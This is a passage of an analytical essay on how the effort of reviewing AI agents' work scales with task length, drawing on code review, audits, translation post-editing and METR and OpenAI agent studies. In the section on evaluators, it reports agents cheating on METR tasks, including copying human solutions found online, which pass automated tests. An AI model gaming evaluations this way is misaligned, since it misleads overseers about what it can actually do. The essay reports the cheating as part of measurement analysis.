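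Some of the best evidence on review quality comes from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when a change touched more directories (odds ratio 0.76), and the number of directories was the most predictive of nine factors. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch it. To keep the detection rate constant, reviewers would presumably have needed extra time for the more scattered changes, so the exponent should be higher at constant quality than in the records.

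None of these studies measured hours while keeping the share of defects found constant. The exponent is well below 1 for days and discussion. It is about 1 for careful reading, but that figure comes from recommended speeds and fixed-size inspections, where it is close to an assumption. The exponent could be higher if reviewers also have to look for clashes between distant parts.

### Code written by agents

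AIDev, a dataset public since 2025, contains 932,791 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). Many studies use a smaller set of about 33,600 pull requests from 2,807 reasonably popular projects.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measures effort as the number of reviews and comments a pull request receives. This number has a correlation of about 0.6 with the size of the change. A model can use size and other early signals to identify the fifth of pull requests that take the most effort. Given one pull request from that fifth and one from the rest, it ranks the first one higher 96 percent of the time.

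Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, had less success with the same source of data. The size of a change and other facts known at submission explained only a modest part of the variation in comments and time to merge. They suspect that reviewers' availability and each team's habits matter a lot. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since it is easier to spot the pull requests that will cause the most discussion than to predict how much each one will cause.

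The number of comments is a poor measure of review time. A reviewer who approves 500 lines without comment may have read them closely or not at all. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures from a vendor, Faros, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent as teams adopted AI. If people tend to give up on reading large changes, some of the changes that take longest to check will appear in the data as having taken no time.

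Large agent changes cause more trouble than small ones, however much effort they take to review. Farrag reports that Destefanis and colleagues found projects merge large changes less often, for every agent they studied. *AgenticFlict* (2026) reports that large changes also run into more merge conflicts, which occur when two people or agents have changed the same code in incompatible ways. Somebody has to resolve these conflicts, but they arise between the agent's change and other people's work, so they aren't direct evidence that the parts of a large change conflict with each other.

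A reviewer often needs to know about code outside the change too. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent edited some documentation, and the reviewer suggested featuring a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. To find out whether reviewers make more comments like this in larger projects, Farrag used a program to search 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing items outside the change. Larger projects contain more names and so produce more accidental matches, which Farrag estimated separately for projects of each size.

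About 6.5 percent of the comments mentioned something outside the change, and the odds of this rose by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. One such increase would raise a 6.5 percent share to about 8.6 percent. Most of the rise seems to occur between small projects and those with a few thousand files. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so this doesn't seem to be a weakness specific to agents.

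This is mildly reassuring about review effort. A long task can build up a large codebase, so each later part has more existing code to fit. If reviewers had to bring up far more of that code as the project grew, β would be well above 1. A rise of two percentage points doesn't suggest that. However, the program misses many references, and comments include only what reviewers decided to write down. A reviewer may spend an hour searching a large codebase for an existing function and never mention it.

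### Audits and lawsuits

Auditors can't read every record, so they test samples and rely on the client's internal controls. In accounting research, regressions of audit fees on the client's assets typically give an exponent of roughly one half, so a client ten times as large pays about three times as much. This suggests that checking can grow more slowly than the thing being checked, although fees also depend on risk and bargaining, and they leave out the hours that large companies' own audit departments spend on part of the checking.

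An auditor's standard also changes with the size of the client. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter, and they usually set that threshold as a percentage of something like profit or assets. Suppose they pick dollars at random from the books and check the entry that each one belongs to. If they find no errors, the number of checks they need for 95 percent confidence is about

$$n \approx 3 \times \frac{\text{total value}}{\text{largest tolerable error}}$$

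For a company with $100 million on its books and a tolerable error of $1 million, auditors need 300 checks. For a company with $1 billion and a tolerable error of $10 million, they still need 300, so the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the books and the exponent is 0. But if an error of more than $1 million would be just as harmful to the larger company, they need 3,000 checks, so the number grows in proportion to size and the exponent is 1.

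Lawyers face the same choice when they have to hand over every relevant document in a lawsuit. They often let software sort the documents and then check a random sample of the discarded ones. Suppose they have found 40,000 relevant documents and discarded a million. If a sample of 300 discarded documents contains nothing relevant, they can be about 95 percent confident that they missed fewer than 10,000, and so found at least 80 percent. In a case ten times as large, the same result from a sample of 300 would still show that they had found at least 80 percent, but they could have missed as many as 100,000 documents. To be as confident that they missed fewer than 10,000, they would have to check 3,000 and again find nothing relevant.

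So the very low exponents in these fields depend on accepting more errors in larger jobs. That may be fine for an agent labeling photos but not for one writing a payment system.

### The Kepler conjecture

A mathematical proof is an extreme case, because a single false step can invalidate it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof was hundreds of pages long and relied on a large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees to check it. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but couldn't certify all of it and had no energy left to continue. The journal published it in 2005.

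One proof isn't enough to estimate an exponent, because there is no shorter version to compare it with. But it shows that when reviewers can't skip anything, checking can take a large fraction of the time needed to do the work, and the reviewers may still end up less certain than they wanted. In response, Hales led a team that rewrote the proof so that a computer could verify each step, finishing in 2014. This made the final check easy, but it took years of extra work. For an agent's month-long proof, review effort should include any of this rewriting that people, rather than the agent, have to do.

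### From lines of code to task length

All these exponents relate review to lines, pages or dollars, whereas β relates it to the time a person would need to do the task. If checking time grows with size to the power b, and the time to do the work grows with size to the power c, then

$$\beta = \frac{b}{c}$$

Large programs usually take disproportionately long to write. Suppose writing time grows as program length to the power c = 1.1, while reviewers read every line at the same pace, so that b = 1. Then β is about 0.91, which means checking time can grow more slowly than task time. For debugging, the number of lines is almost useless as a measure of the task, since a week's search for a fault can end in a two-line fix.

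In the open-source projects that Rigby and colleagues studied, many reviewers were developing the same part of the system and only had to learn about the latest small change. A reviewer gets no such gradual introduction when an agent works alone for a month and delivers everything at the end. If agents delivered their work in small stages, the evidence from open-source projects would be more relevant, though somebody would still have to check each stage.

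The Cisco study also found very few defects in the roughly 15 percent of reviews where the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer. The notes might have made reviewers less critical, but after reading 300 of these reviews SmartBear concluded that authors were finding their own mistakes as they wrote the explanations, according to AgileConnection. Agents can produce such notes at almost no cost, but they may not find their own mistakes by writing them, and a fluent explanation of wrong code could easily make checking worse.

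People can only read so fast and concentrate for so long, whoever wrote the code. Suppose a person writes 60 lines an hour, or about 10,000 in a working month of 167 hours. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer needs nine minutes to check an hour's work and 25 hours to check a month's, a checking ratio of 15 percent in both cases. If checking time instead grew with lines to the power of 0.13, as elapsed time did in the open-source projects, the month's work would take about 17 minutes to check, and the reviewer would have to read more than 550 lines a minute.

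## What does the post-editing of machine translation show?

Translators often work in software that times them automatically, whereas code reviewers seldom record how long they spend reading. Translation is therefore one of the few fields with years of logged data on people checking machine output. Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. It started to replace ordinary translation in the 2000s, according to Machine Translate's *Post-editing (human translation)*. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, quotes a software company that called it the dominant method by 2020. Like the work of AI agents, machine translations are usually fluent and partly wrong, with the errors unmarked.

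### How post-editors work

Post-editors see the original next to the machine translation, split into segments that are mostly single sentences. In light post-editing, they only make sure that readers will understand the main points, while in full post-editing they correct the text until a client could publish it.

Researchers measure the time post-editing takes, the edits or keystrokes, and the mental effort, a division that goes back to the translation scholar Hans Krings. They can observe mental effort only indirectly, for example through pauses in typing. Time is the closest of these to the checking cost V, but it includes repairs, so V must be lower than the post-editing time.

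The number of edits is a poor measure of how long post-editing takes, although some agencies use it to set translators' pay. Terribile found a correlation of only −0.37 between post-editors' speed and the share of the machine's text that they changed. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) found that the fastest post-editor made the most changes.

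Plitt and Masselot also recorded when translators were typing. Typing took 19 percent of the time in ordinary translation and 10 percent in post-editing. The machine's draft reduced typing time by 70 percent but reduced pauses, when translators read, think and look things up, by only 31 percent. Post-editors therefore spend most of their time on work that a good draft only partly removes.

### How much time post-editing saves

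Plitt and Masselot ran their test at Autodesk, a software company that wanted to know how much money machine translation would save. Twelve translators worked from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish for two days, first without machine translation and then by post-editing different texts. After excluding one translator who had deliberately left some errors uncorrected, Plitt and Masselot found that post-editing raised speed by an average of 74 percent, with individual gains ranging from 20 to 131 percent. Autodesk's reviewers, who didn't know which texts had been post-edited, found errors in a smaller share of the post-edited sentences.

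These figures leave out every sentence that took longer than five minutes. Those sentences were 1.6 percent of the total but took 22 percent of the recorded time. Plitt and Masselot saw nothing in the texts to explain the delays, so many of them were probably breaks. But if some came from hard problems that a translator had to research, the figures leave out some of the most time-consuming checking.

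Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, cite the Autodesk result as a 74 percent reduction in time, but a 74 percent increase in speed means only 43 percent less time. Their own experiment was more tightly controlled. They hired 16 translators for each of three languages, Arabic, French and German, and gave them 27 Wikipedia sentences, some with a Google Translate draft and some without. Post-editing was faster on average in all three languages, and online raters also preferred the results. Still, six of the 16 German translators were faster without the draft.

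Earlier results were less encouraging. According to Green and colleagues, Krings found around 1990 that post-editing took 7 percent less time than translation on paper but 20 percent more on a screen. He also asked people to think aloud, which slowed them down by nearly a third.

Both the Autodesk test and the Wikipedia experiment predate neural machine translation, which produces much more fluent text. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested a neural system with the four in-house translators of a banking and finance team. Three of them got faster. According to Terribile, speeds rose from 585 to 934 words an hour for German to French, but only from 453 to 495 for German to Italian. Each language had at most two translators, so the difference may be due to the individual translators.

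Terribile's own study is far larger, covering 90 million words that 879 translators and revisers processed for one agency, TranslateMedia, between 2019 and mid-2021. Post-editing was 66 percent faster than ordinary translation on average, which means it took about 40 percent less time. English to French was 130 percent faster, while English to Swedish was 7 percent slower across more than a million post-edited words. For English to Polish, the average gain was 18 percent, but that depends on the 11 percent of jobs with extreme speeds. Without those jobs, post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, compared with 544 for ordinary translation with extreme speeds also excluded.

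TranslateMedia tended to choose well-structured, repetitive texts for post-editing. These might have been quicker to translate anyway, which probably makes post-editing look better than it is. The software also deletes any period of more than two minutes without activity. This removes breaks but also longer research, so it could bias the comparison either way.

For large language models, the most useful timing evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024). The study recruited 300 professional translators and randomly gave them either one of 13 models or no AI help. The texts took about ten minutes each without AI and 31 percent less time with a model. The translations done with a model were also graded slightly higher, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants could use the models however they liked, so this wasn't strictly post-editing.

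In the table, speeds are converted into time saved, which is only approximate for averages over many jobs.

| Study | Type of system | Average time saved | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plitt and Masselot | Statistical | 43% | 17% to 57% between translators |
| *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* | Neural | 37% into French, 8% into Italian | One of four translators no faster |
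| Terribile | Neural | 40% | 57% saved to 8% lost between language pairs |
| Merali | Large language models | 31% | Larger models helped slower translators more |

Machine translation improved enormously over these years, but the savings didn't clearly grow. The studies differ too much in their texts, translators and languages to establish a plateau, and Merali's average includes some weak models. In Merali's experiment, translators took 12 percent less time for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model. Current models are much stronger than the best one Merali tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may well save more. But a better model mainly reduces the repairs needed, so the savings have a limit as long as somebody has to read every sentence against the original.

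### What the check alone costs

At TranslateMedia, a second linguist revises every text, whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. Revision is closer than post-editing to a pure check. The middle half of jobs ran at 330 to 820 words an hour for ordinary translation and 1,990 to 5,540 for revision of post-edited texts. Dividing the translation speed by the revision speed at each end of these ranges gives a checking ratio of 15 to 17 percent.

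That figure is probably too low for raw machine output, because a post-editor has already corrected the text. Post-editing takes about 60 percent as long as ordinary translation, but that share is too high as an estimate of checking because it includes repairs. The checking ratio for a raw machine translation of publishable quality is therefore likely between 15 and 60 percent. The minimum is much lower. At 330 words a minute, the fastest reading speed Terribile considers, you could read 1,000 words of the original and their translation in six minutes, or 3 to 8 percent of the usual translation time. But few people could spot a subtle mistranslation at that pace.

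Revisers also checked post-edited texts 38 percent faster than human translations, although the agency asked for the same quality and paid the same rate. Terribile suggests that the revisers may have taken post-editing less seriously, or that the texts may have been easier or better. If the revisers were less careful, the 15 to 17 percent figure partly reflects skimming, as in code review.

### Can software show where to look?

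Quality estimation programs predict how good a translation is without comparing it to a correct version. Agencies use them to sort machine translations, and *LangMark* (2025) describes a proposal to leave segments above a certain predicted quality unedited. If the predictions were reliable, editors could skip most of a good translation, and checking time would depend on the number of doubtful segments instead of the length of the text.

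In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlighting doubtful words helps post-editors. In their main experiment, 24 professionals post-edited medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights from a trained quality estimation model, from the translation system's own uncertainty, or from the edits of three other professionals. Results with this last kind show roughly how well an excellent highlighting program could do.

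None of the highlights made post-editors consistently faster. When Sarti and colleagues compared the same people with and without highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Editing time depended much more on who was editing and which segment they had. A statistical model that included both factors explained 93 percent of the variation in editing time, compared with 41 percent without them.

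The highlights did make the check somewhat better. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations, and people with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of them. Yet most participants said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Since the highlights also missed errors, some reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". That seems reasonable, because highlights save reading time only if people can trust the unhighlighted text.

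Seeing which words a language model changes in a second pass doesn't necessarily help people find a translation's weak spots either. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examines models that revise a draft translation of a literary text. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, changed between 13 and 29 percent of the words, depending on the language. The words it changed were no more likely than randomly chosen words to have had low confidence in the first draft, and the other models showed the same pattern.

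### Does the time per word rise with length?

Translators usually charge by the word. Green and colleagues advertised their job at 8.5 cents per word of the original, which they call a common rate for general text. A flat rate makes sense if a text twice as long takes twice as long to post-edit, so the continued use of flat rates is weak evidence that the exponent β is around 1. But translators can also keep a flat rate profitable by checking long texts less thoroughly. They may also get faster as they learn a document's vocabulary, which could hide the extra work of keeping a longer document consistent.

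The Autodesk data allow a direct comparison, though only for sentences. For sentences of up to 35 words, Plitt and Masselot fitted straight lines to the average time in seconds. With x for the number of words,

$$T_{\text{translate}} = 4.64x + 12.2 \qquad T_{\text{post-edit}} = 2.99x + 3.0$$

Post-editing takes 51 percent as long as translating for a five-word sentence and 62 percent as long for a 35-word one. Over that range, post-editing time grows roughly as translation time to the power 1.12. Translation has a fixed time of about 12 seconds per sentence, compared with 3 for post-editing, so a draft saves the largest share of time on short sentences. If the linear trends continued indefinitely, the ratio would level off at 64 percent and the exponent would fall to 1. Sentences longer than 35 words were rare, but they seemed to slow post-editing more than translation.

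None of this shows what happens over a whole document. Green and colleagues showed translators the sentences in order, but didn't show them the full document or let them go back to revise. Autodesk's texts often had gaps between sentences. These designs make timing easier, but they also remove much of the work of comparing distant parts of a text, which is one of the main reasons to expect a β above 1. Merali's ten-minute texts are also too short to require much of this work.

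TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs averaged about 1,900 words, or roughly two to six hours of ordinary translation. Terribile compares languages and translators and doesn't estimate an exponent, but TranslateMedia's records include the word count and speed of each job, so someone could use them to estimate one over a much wider range of lengths.

### Errors that no single sentence contains

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) show in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that checking a translation sentence by sentence can miss problems. Researchers had claimed, based on ratings of single sentences, that a Chinese-to-English system translated news as well as professionals did. Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of both single sentences and whole articles.

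The raters judged which translation better conveyed the original. For single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, a difference that could be chance. For whole articles, they preferred the human translation 104 times and the machine one 74 times. When they judged only the quality of the English, they preferred the human translation for both sentences and articles, but they chose the machine translation in 32 percent of all ratings for sentences and 22 percent for articles.

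One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". Within six sentences, the machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who saw only the sentence with "WeChat Move" might accept it as the app's name.

A post-editor who treats each sentence separately can therefore work at a steady pace and still miss a growing share of the errors as texts get longer. The time logs would show a β of 1 despite the missed errors. The post-editor can find some of these errors without comparing every pair of sentences, by checking each use of a name against a glossary. A glossary is less useful when a character in chapter 20 knows something that the translation left out of chapter 3.

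Läubli and colleagues measured preferences rather than time, so they provide no exponent. Their articles averaged only eight sentences, and the raters often disagreed with each other. The system also translated each sentence without seeing the others, which made inconsistencies almost certain. Language models can now process a whole document, and *LangMark* cites evidence that this context improves their corrections. They probably produce fewer inconsistencies, but those that remain may be further apart.

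Researchers are still collecting the data needed to answer this question. *APEX-VW* (2026) is a set of English-to-Spanish healthcare translations produced by different systems, including one from OpenAI. It assigns each document to one system and one post-editor, so researchers can study how problems spread through a text.

### How similar is an agent's project?

A translator can check nearly every sentence of the output against a counterpart in the original that determines what it should mean, without first working out what the client wanted. The reviewer of an agent's project may have one page of instructions for a month of work. The reviewer then has nothing to compare much of the result with and has to reconstruct the reasons for it. The closest parallel among agent projects is Sumner's translation of Bun, where the old program served as the original.

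Repairs are also easier in translation. A translator can delete a hopeless sentence and redo it with little more effort than translating it from scratch would have taken. If an agent chose the wrong database design in the first week, the reviewer may have to discard everything built on it. Both differences suggest that checking a long project would take a larger share of the work than checking a translation, and would probably grow faster with length.

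In other ways, translation makes AI look worse than it is. A careful reader has to check every translated sentence because all of them are part of the product, but much of an agent's work doesn't appear in the final product. A two-line fix that took a week of debugging may take only ten minutes to test. Post-editing also shows that flawed output can be valuable. METR counts a nearly correct result as a failure when it measures time horizons, but translators save around 40 percent of their time by using drafts they still have to correct.

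## What happens to horizons when people judge the work instead of automatic tests?

METR's scoring program fails work that is nearly right, but it can also pass work that nobody would want to use. A patch (a change to a program's code) may pass every test and still break a feature the tests don't cover, or be so badly written that the next programmer can't work with it. METR has run two studies to find out how often this happens. Both used holistic review, in which people judge whether they could use the result, including whatever the tests leave out.

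### Would the maintainers accept it?

The larger study, from March 2026, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from 500 real issues in open-source projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and passes if its patch satisfies a set of tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which patches go into a project. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, covering 95 of the issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

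The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes, as in their normal work. To see how strict they were, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written for the same issues and that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them.

Maintainers turned down about a third of the code that their own projects had once approved. Lee notes that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a task was done well, and these maintainers clearly disagreed with the earlier approvals. Most of their objections must have been fairly small, since they rated the average human patch as 90 percent of the way to being acceptable.

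METR corrects for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the correction, the difference is 35 points. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, in which case 68 percent is too high a baseline and the corrected gap is too large.

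The tests rarely rejected good patches. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a good one for only 1 of 27 issues.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the extra patches for poor code quality, so its acceptance rate barely improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models, even though it passed about as many tests.

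METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the study easier for the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage to human contributors, who normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Many patches may have needed only a comment and a second try, though somebody would have had to read the patch to write the comment.

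### From 50 minutes to 8

SWE-bench gives the length of each task as a range, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR used the geometric mean of each range, which is 30 minutes for that example. It then fitted its usual curve twice, once to the test results and once to the maintainers' decisions. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two rounded horizons, so it is approximate.

| Model | 50 percent horizon, tests | 50 percent horizon, maintainers | Ratio |
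|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

METR estimates that automatic tests overstate Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold, although the tests' scores were only about twice the maintainers' scores. The gap in horizons is larger because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate moves the 50 percent point a long way.

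Suppose the maintainers accept a fixed share c of the patches that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. The chance of an acceptable result is then c times the chance of passing. Setting this to one half in METR's formula gives

$$\frac{h_{\text{review}}}{h_{\text{tests}}} = (2c - 1)^{1/k}$$

where k is the slope of the original curve. Take k as 0.6, about the value for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks. If maintainers accept 80 percent of passing patches, a 50-minute horizon falls to 21 minutes. If they accept two-thirds, it falls to 8. If they accept half or fewer, there is no 50 percent horizon at all, because even a task on which the agent always passes the tests has at most an even chance of being acceptable.

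The slope on SWE-bench may be different, so the match with Sonnet 4.5 is partly luck. But under the formula, the horizon can drop sevenfold even if reviewers are no harsher on long tasks than on short ones.

The exact horizons are not very reliable. Few of SWE-bench's tasks are long, and METR had to extrapolate beyond most of its data for some of the 50 percent points. It also left out the weighting it uses for its main chart, where GPT-5 has a horizon of more than two hours instead of 39 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and much stronger ones have come out since.

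It is unclear whether the gap is growing over time. Scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but this depends on which models and projects are included. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. For scikit-learn alone, scores from maintainers rose faster. METR also compared how quickly the two kinds of horizon double, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −158 to 2 months.

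For each patch, the maintainers also recorded how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write a proper patch themselves. Dividing the first time by the second would give the checking ratio V/L directly, from people who know the code, but METR's write-up doesn't report either number. Even with both, estimating the checking exponent β would be difficult, because the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average and most of the tasks were short.

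### Larger patches

METR had tried holistic review on larger changes the year before, in its August 2025 *Research Update*, which covers 18 tasks from two big open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The human-written patches for these tasks averaged over 500 lines and took the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji.

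An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found that none was usable as it was. The table gives the share of patches with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4 patches) | Failed the tests (11 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
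| Formatting and similar errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Test results were a good guide to whether the code worked, but almost no guide to the other faults. Every patch had at least three of the five kinds of fault, so bad patches might be quick to reject, since a reviewer can see in seconds that the documentation is missing. Accepting a patch takes longer because the reviewer has to look for every kind of fault. As agents get better and more of their work is acceptable, the average check could therefore take longer.

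METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each patch, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the maintainers had originally taken. These are rough guesses by people who could see the human version, and they cover only repair time, which the checking cost V does not include. Still, a draft that needs 26 minutes of repair can be worth having when the whole job takes 78.

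The tasks were probably not unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's main suite, so a 38 percent pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what one would expect. The drop from 38 percent to zero came from judging the same kind of work by a different standard.

However, that standard was high. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and require thorough tests and documentation, which matter much less for a script that somebody will run once. The agent was also fairly basic, and METR thinks better instructions might have closed some of the gap.

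### Evaluators have to check too

In several attempts in the August study, the agent found the human solution to its task online. METR excluded those attempts, then read all the others on the same tasks and found a few more. The tests couldn't have detected this, because a copied solution passes them.

The problem became much worse with later models. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the agent cheated. METR presumably counted cheating as failure for the lowest figure and as success for the highest. It didn't consider these figures robust.

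The shallow curve exaggerates the difference here too. With a slope of 0.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours means the agent succeeds on 45 percent of 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours means it succeeds on 84 percent. Reclassifying a minority of the attempts on the longest tasks is enough to change the estimated horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours. Two of the three estimates are also far longer than any task in the suite METR introduced that January.

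Anyone using the agent's work would normally prefer the strict figure, because a result that passes the automatic scoring without doing the task is worthless to them. But to calculate that figure, METR's reviewers have to decide which successes were genuine. The headline number for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depended on human judgment, even though METR had chosen its tasks so that a program could score them.

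### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents succeed at requests from its researchers. Unlike benchmark tasks, such requests usually come with neither a clear description nor a finished set of tests. An AI classifier decides whether each request succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which probably include many of the tasks that are hardest to check.

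In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI counts interventions but doesn't time them, so one could be a quick hint or an hour of debugging. Either way, somebody had to notice that the agent needed help. Neither a time horizon nor the time spent reviewing the final result would include this checking during the task.

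OpenAI followed up in November with success rates for agents working without help, which are in the first two rows of the table. The other two rows come from solving METR's formula for h and k, assuming that the typical task length in each group is the geometric mean of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
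| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

By this estimate, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, a little faster than METR's long-run trend and slower than its recent one. The 80 percent horizon hardly moved because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. That flattened the curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon relative to the 50 percent one. Both 80 percent values are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table, so they could easily be wrong.

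Part of the improvement may not be real either. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could matter a lot because success rates vary so much by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A team that gave its agents equal numbers of each would see a 52 percent success rate. If it then shifted to 70 percent monitoring, the rate would rise to 63 percent without any improvement in the agents.

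TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories, ranging from 69 percent for communication to 43 percent for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58 percent. According to the article, agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. Infobae reports that some of OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale.

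### Naam's critique

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these figures show that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He is a futurist and science fiction writer who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Besides OpenAI's figures, he uses a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but that chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

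Naam projects his benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, five more points on the index correspond to roughly twice the 80 percent horizon. Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google imply projected horizons of about nine hours and six hours, compared with the minutes he estimates for real work.

Naam blames the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because they are graded automatically. He credits METR with trying to improve its tasks.

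An error in the projection can't easily explain a gap this large. To account for a factor of 33, the projection would have to be off by five doublings, or about 25 points on the index. That is nearly two years of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that TechRadar reports from Epoch. So Naam is probably right that the two kinds of horizon differ greatly, even if 33 is not the right number.

It is less clear that agents do surprisingly badly in real work. Experts may be up to ten times faster than METR's programmers, which can't explain Naam's ratios by itself. But the standard of judgment also matters, and Sonnet 4.5's horizon was six or seven times shorter when METR's maintainers judged its work. Multiplying ten by six gives 60, which is more than either of Naam's ratios, so these two known effects could together account for the whole gap. This is only a rough argument, because the tenfold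 figure is a maximum and the maintainers' factor comes from older models at 50 percent success.

Naam also says that the gap is growing every month, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The estimates in the table above support his claim about the direction. A horizon that doubles every three and a half months, the recent pace on METR's chart, quadruples between March and October. OpenAI's implied 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold and its 80 percent horizon 1.3-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent success and 3 at 80 percent. The 80 percent figure matters more to anyone who wants to skip checking, but it is based on less data.

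METR's investigation of Anthropic, published shortly before Naam's post, points to a less gloomy view of what agents can do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, but according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

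Both findings could be correct. An agent that fails at half of its two-hour tasks can still speed up research considerably if researchers spot the failures quickly. The investigation also measured progress with a capability index based on benchmarks, so it doesn't show that agents are better at messy work than OpenAI's figures suggest.

### A constant factor or a growing gap?

If reviewers reject the same share of passing work at every task length, and the slope of the curve doesn't change, horizons under review grow as fast as horizons under tests but stay shorter by a constant factor. For Sonnet 4.5 that factor is six, which puts horizons under review about nine months behind at the recent growth rate METR measured.

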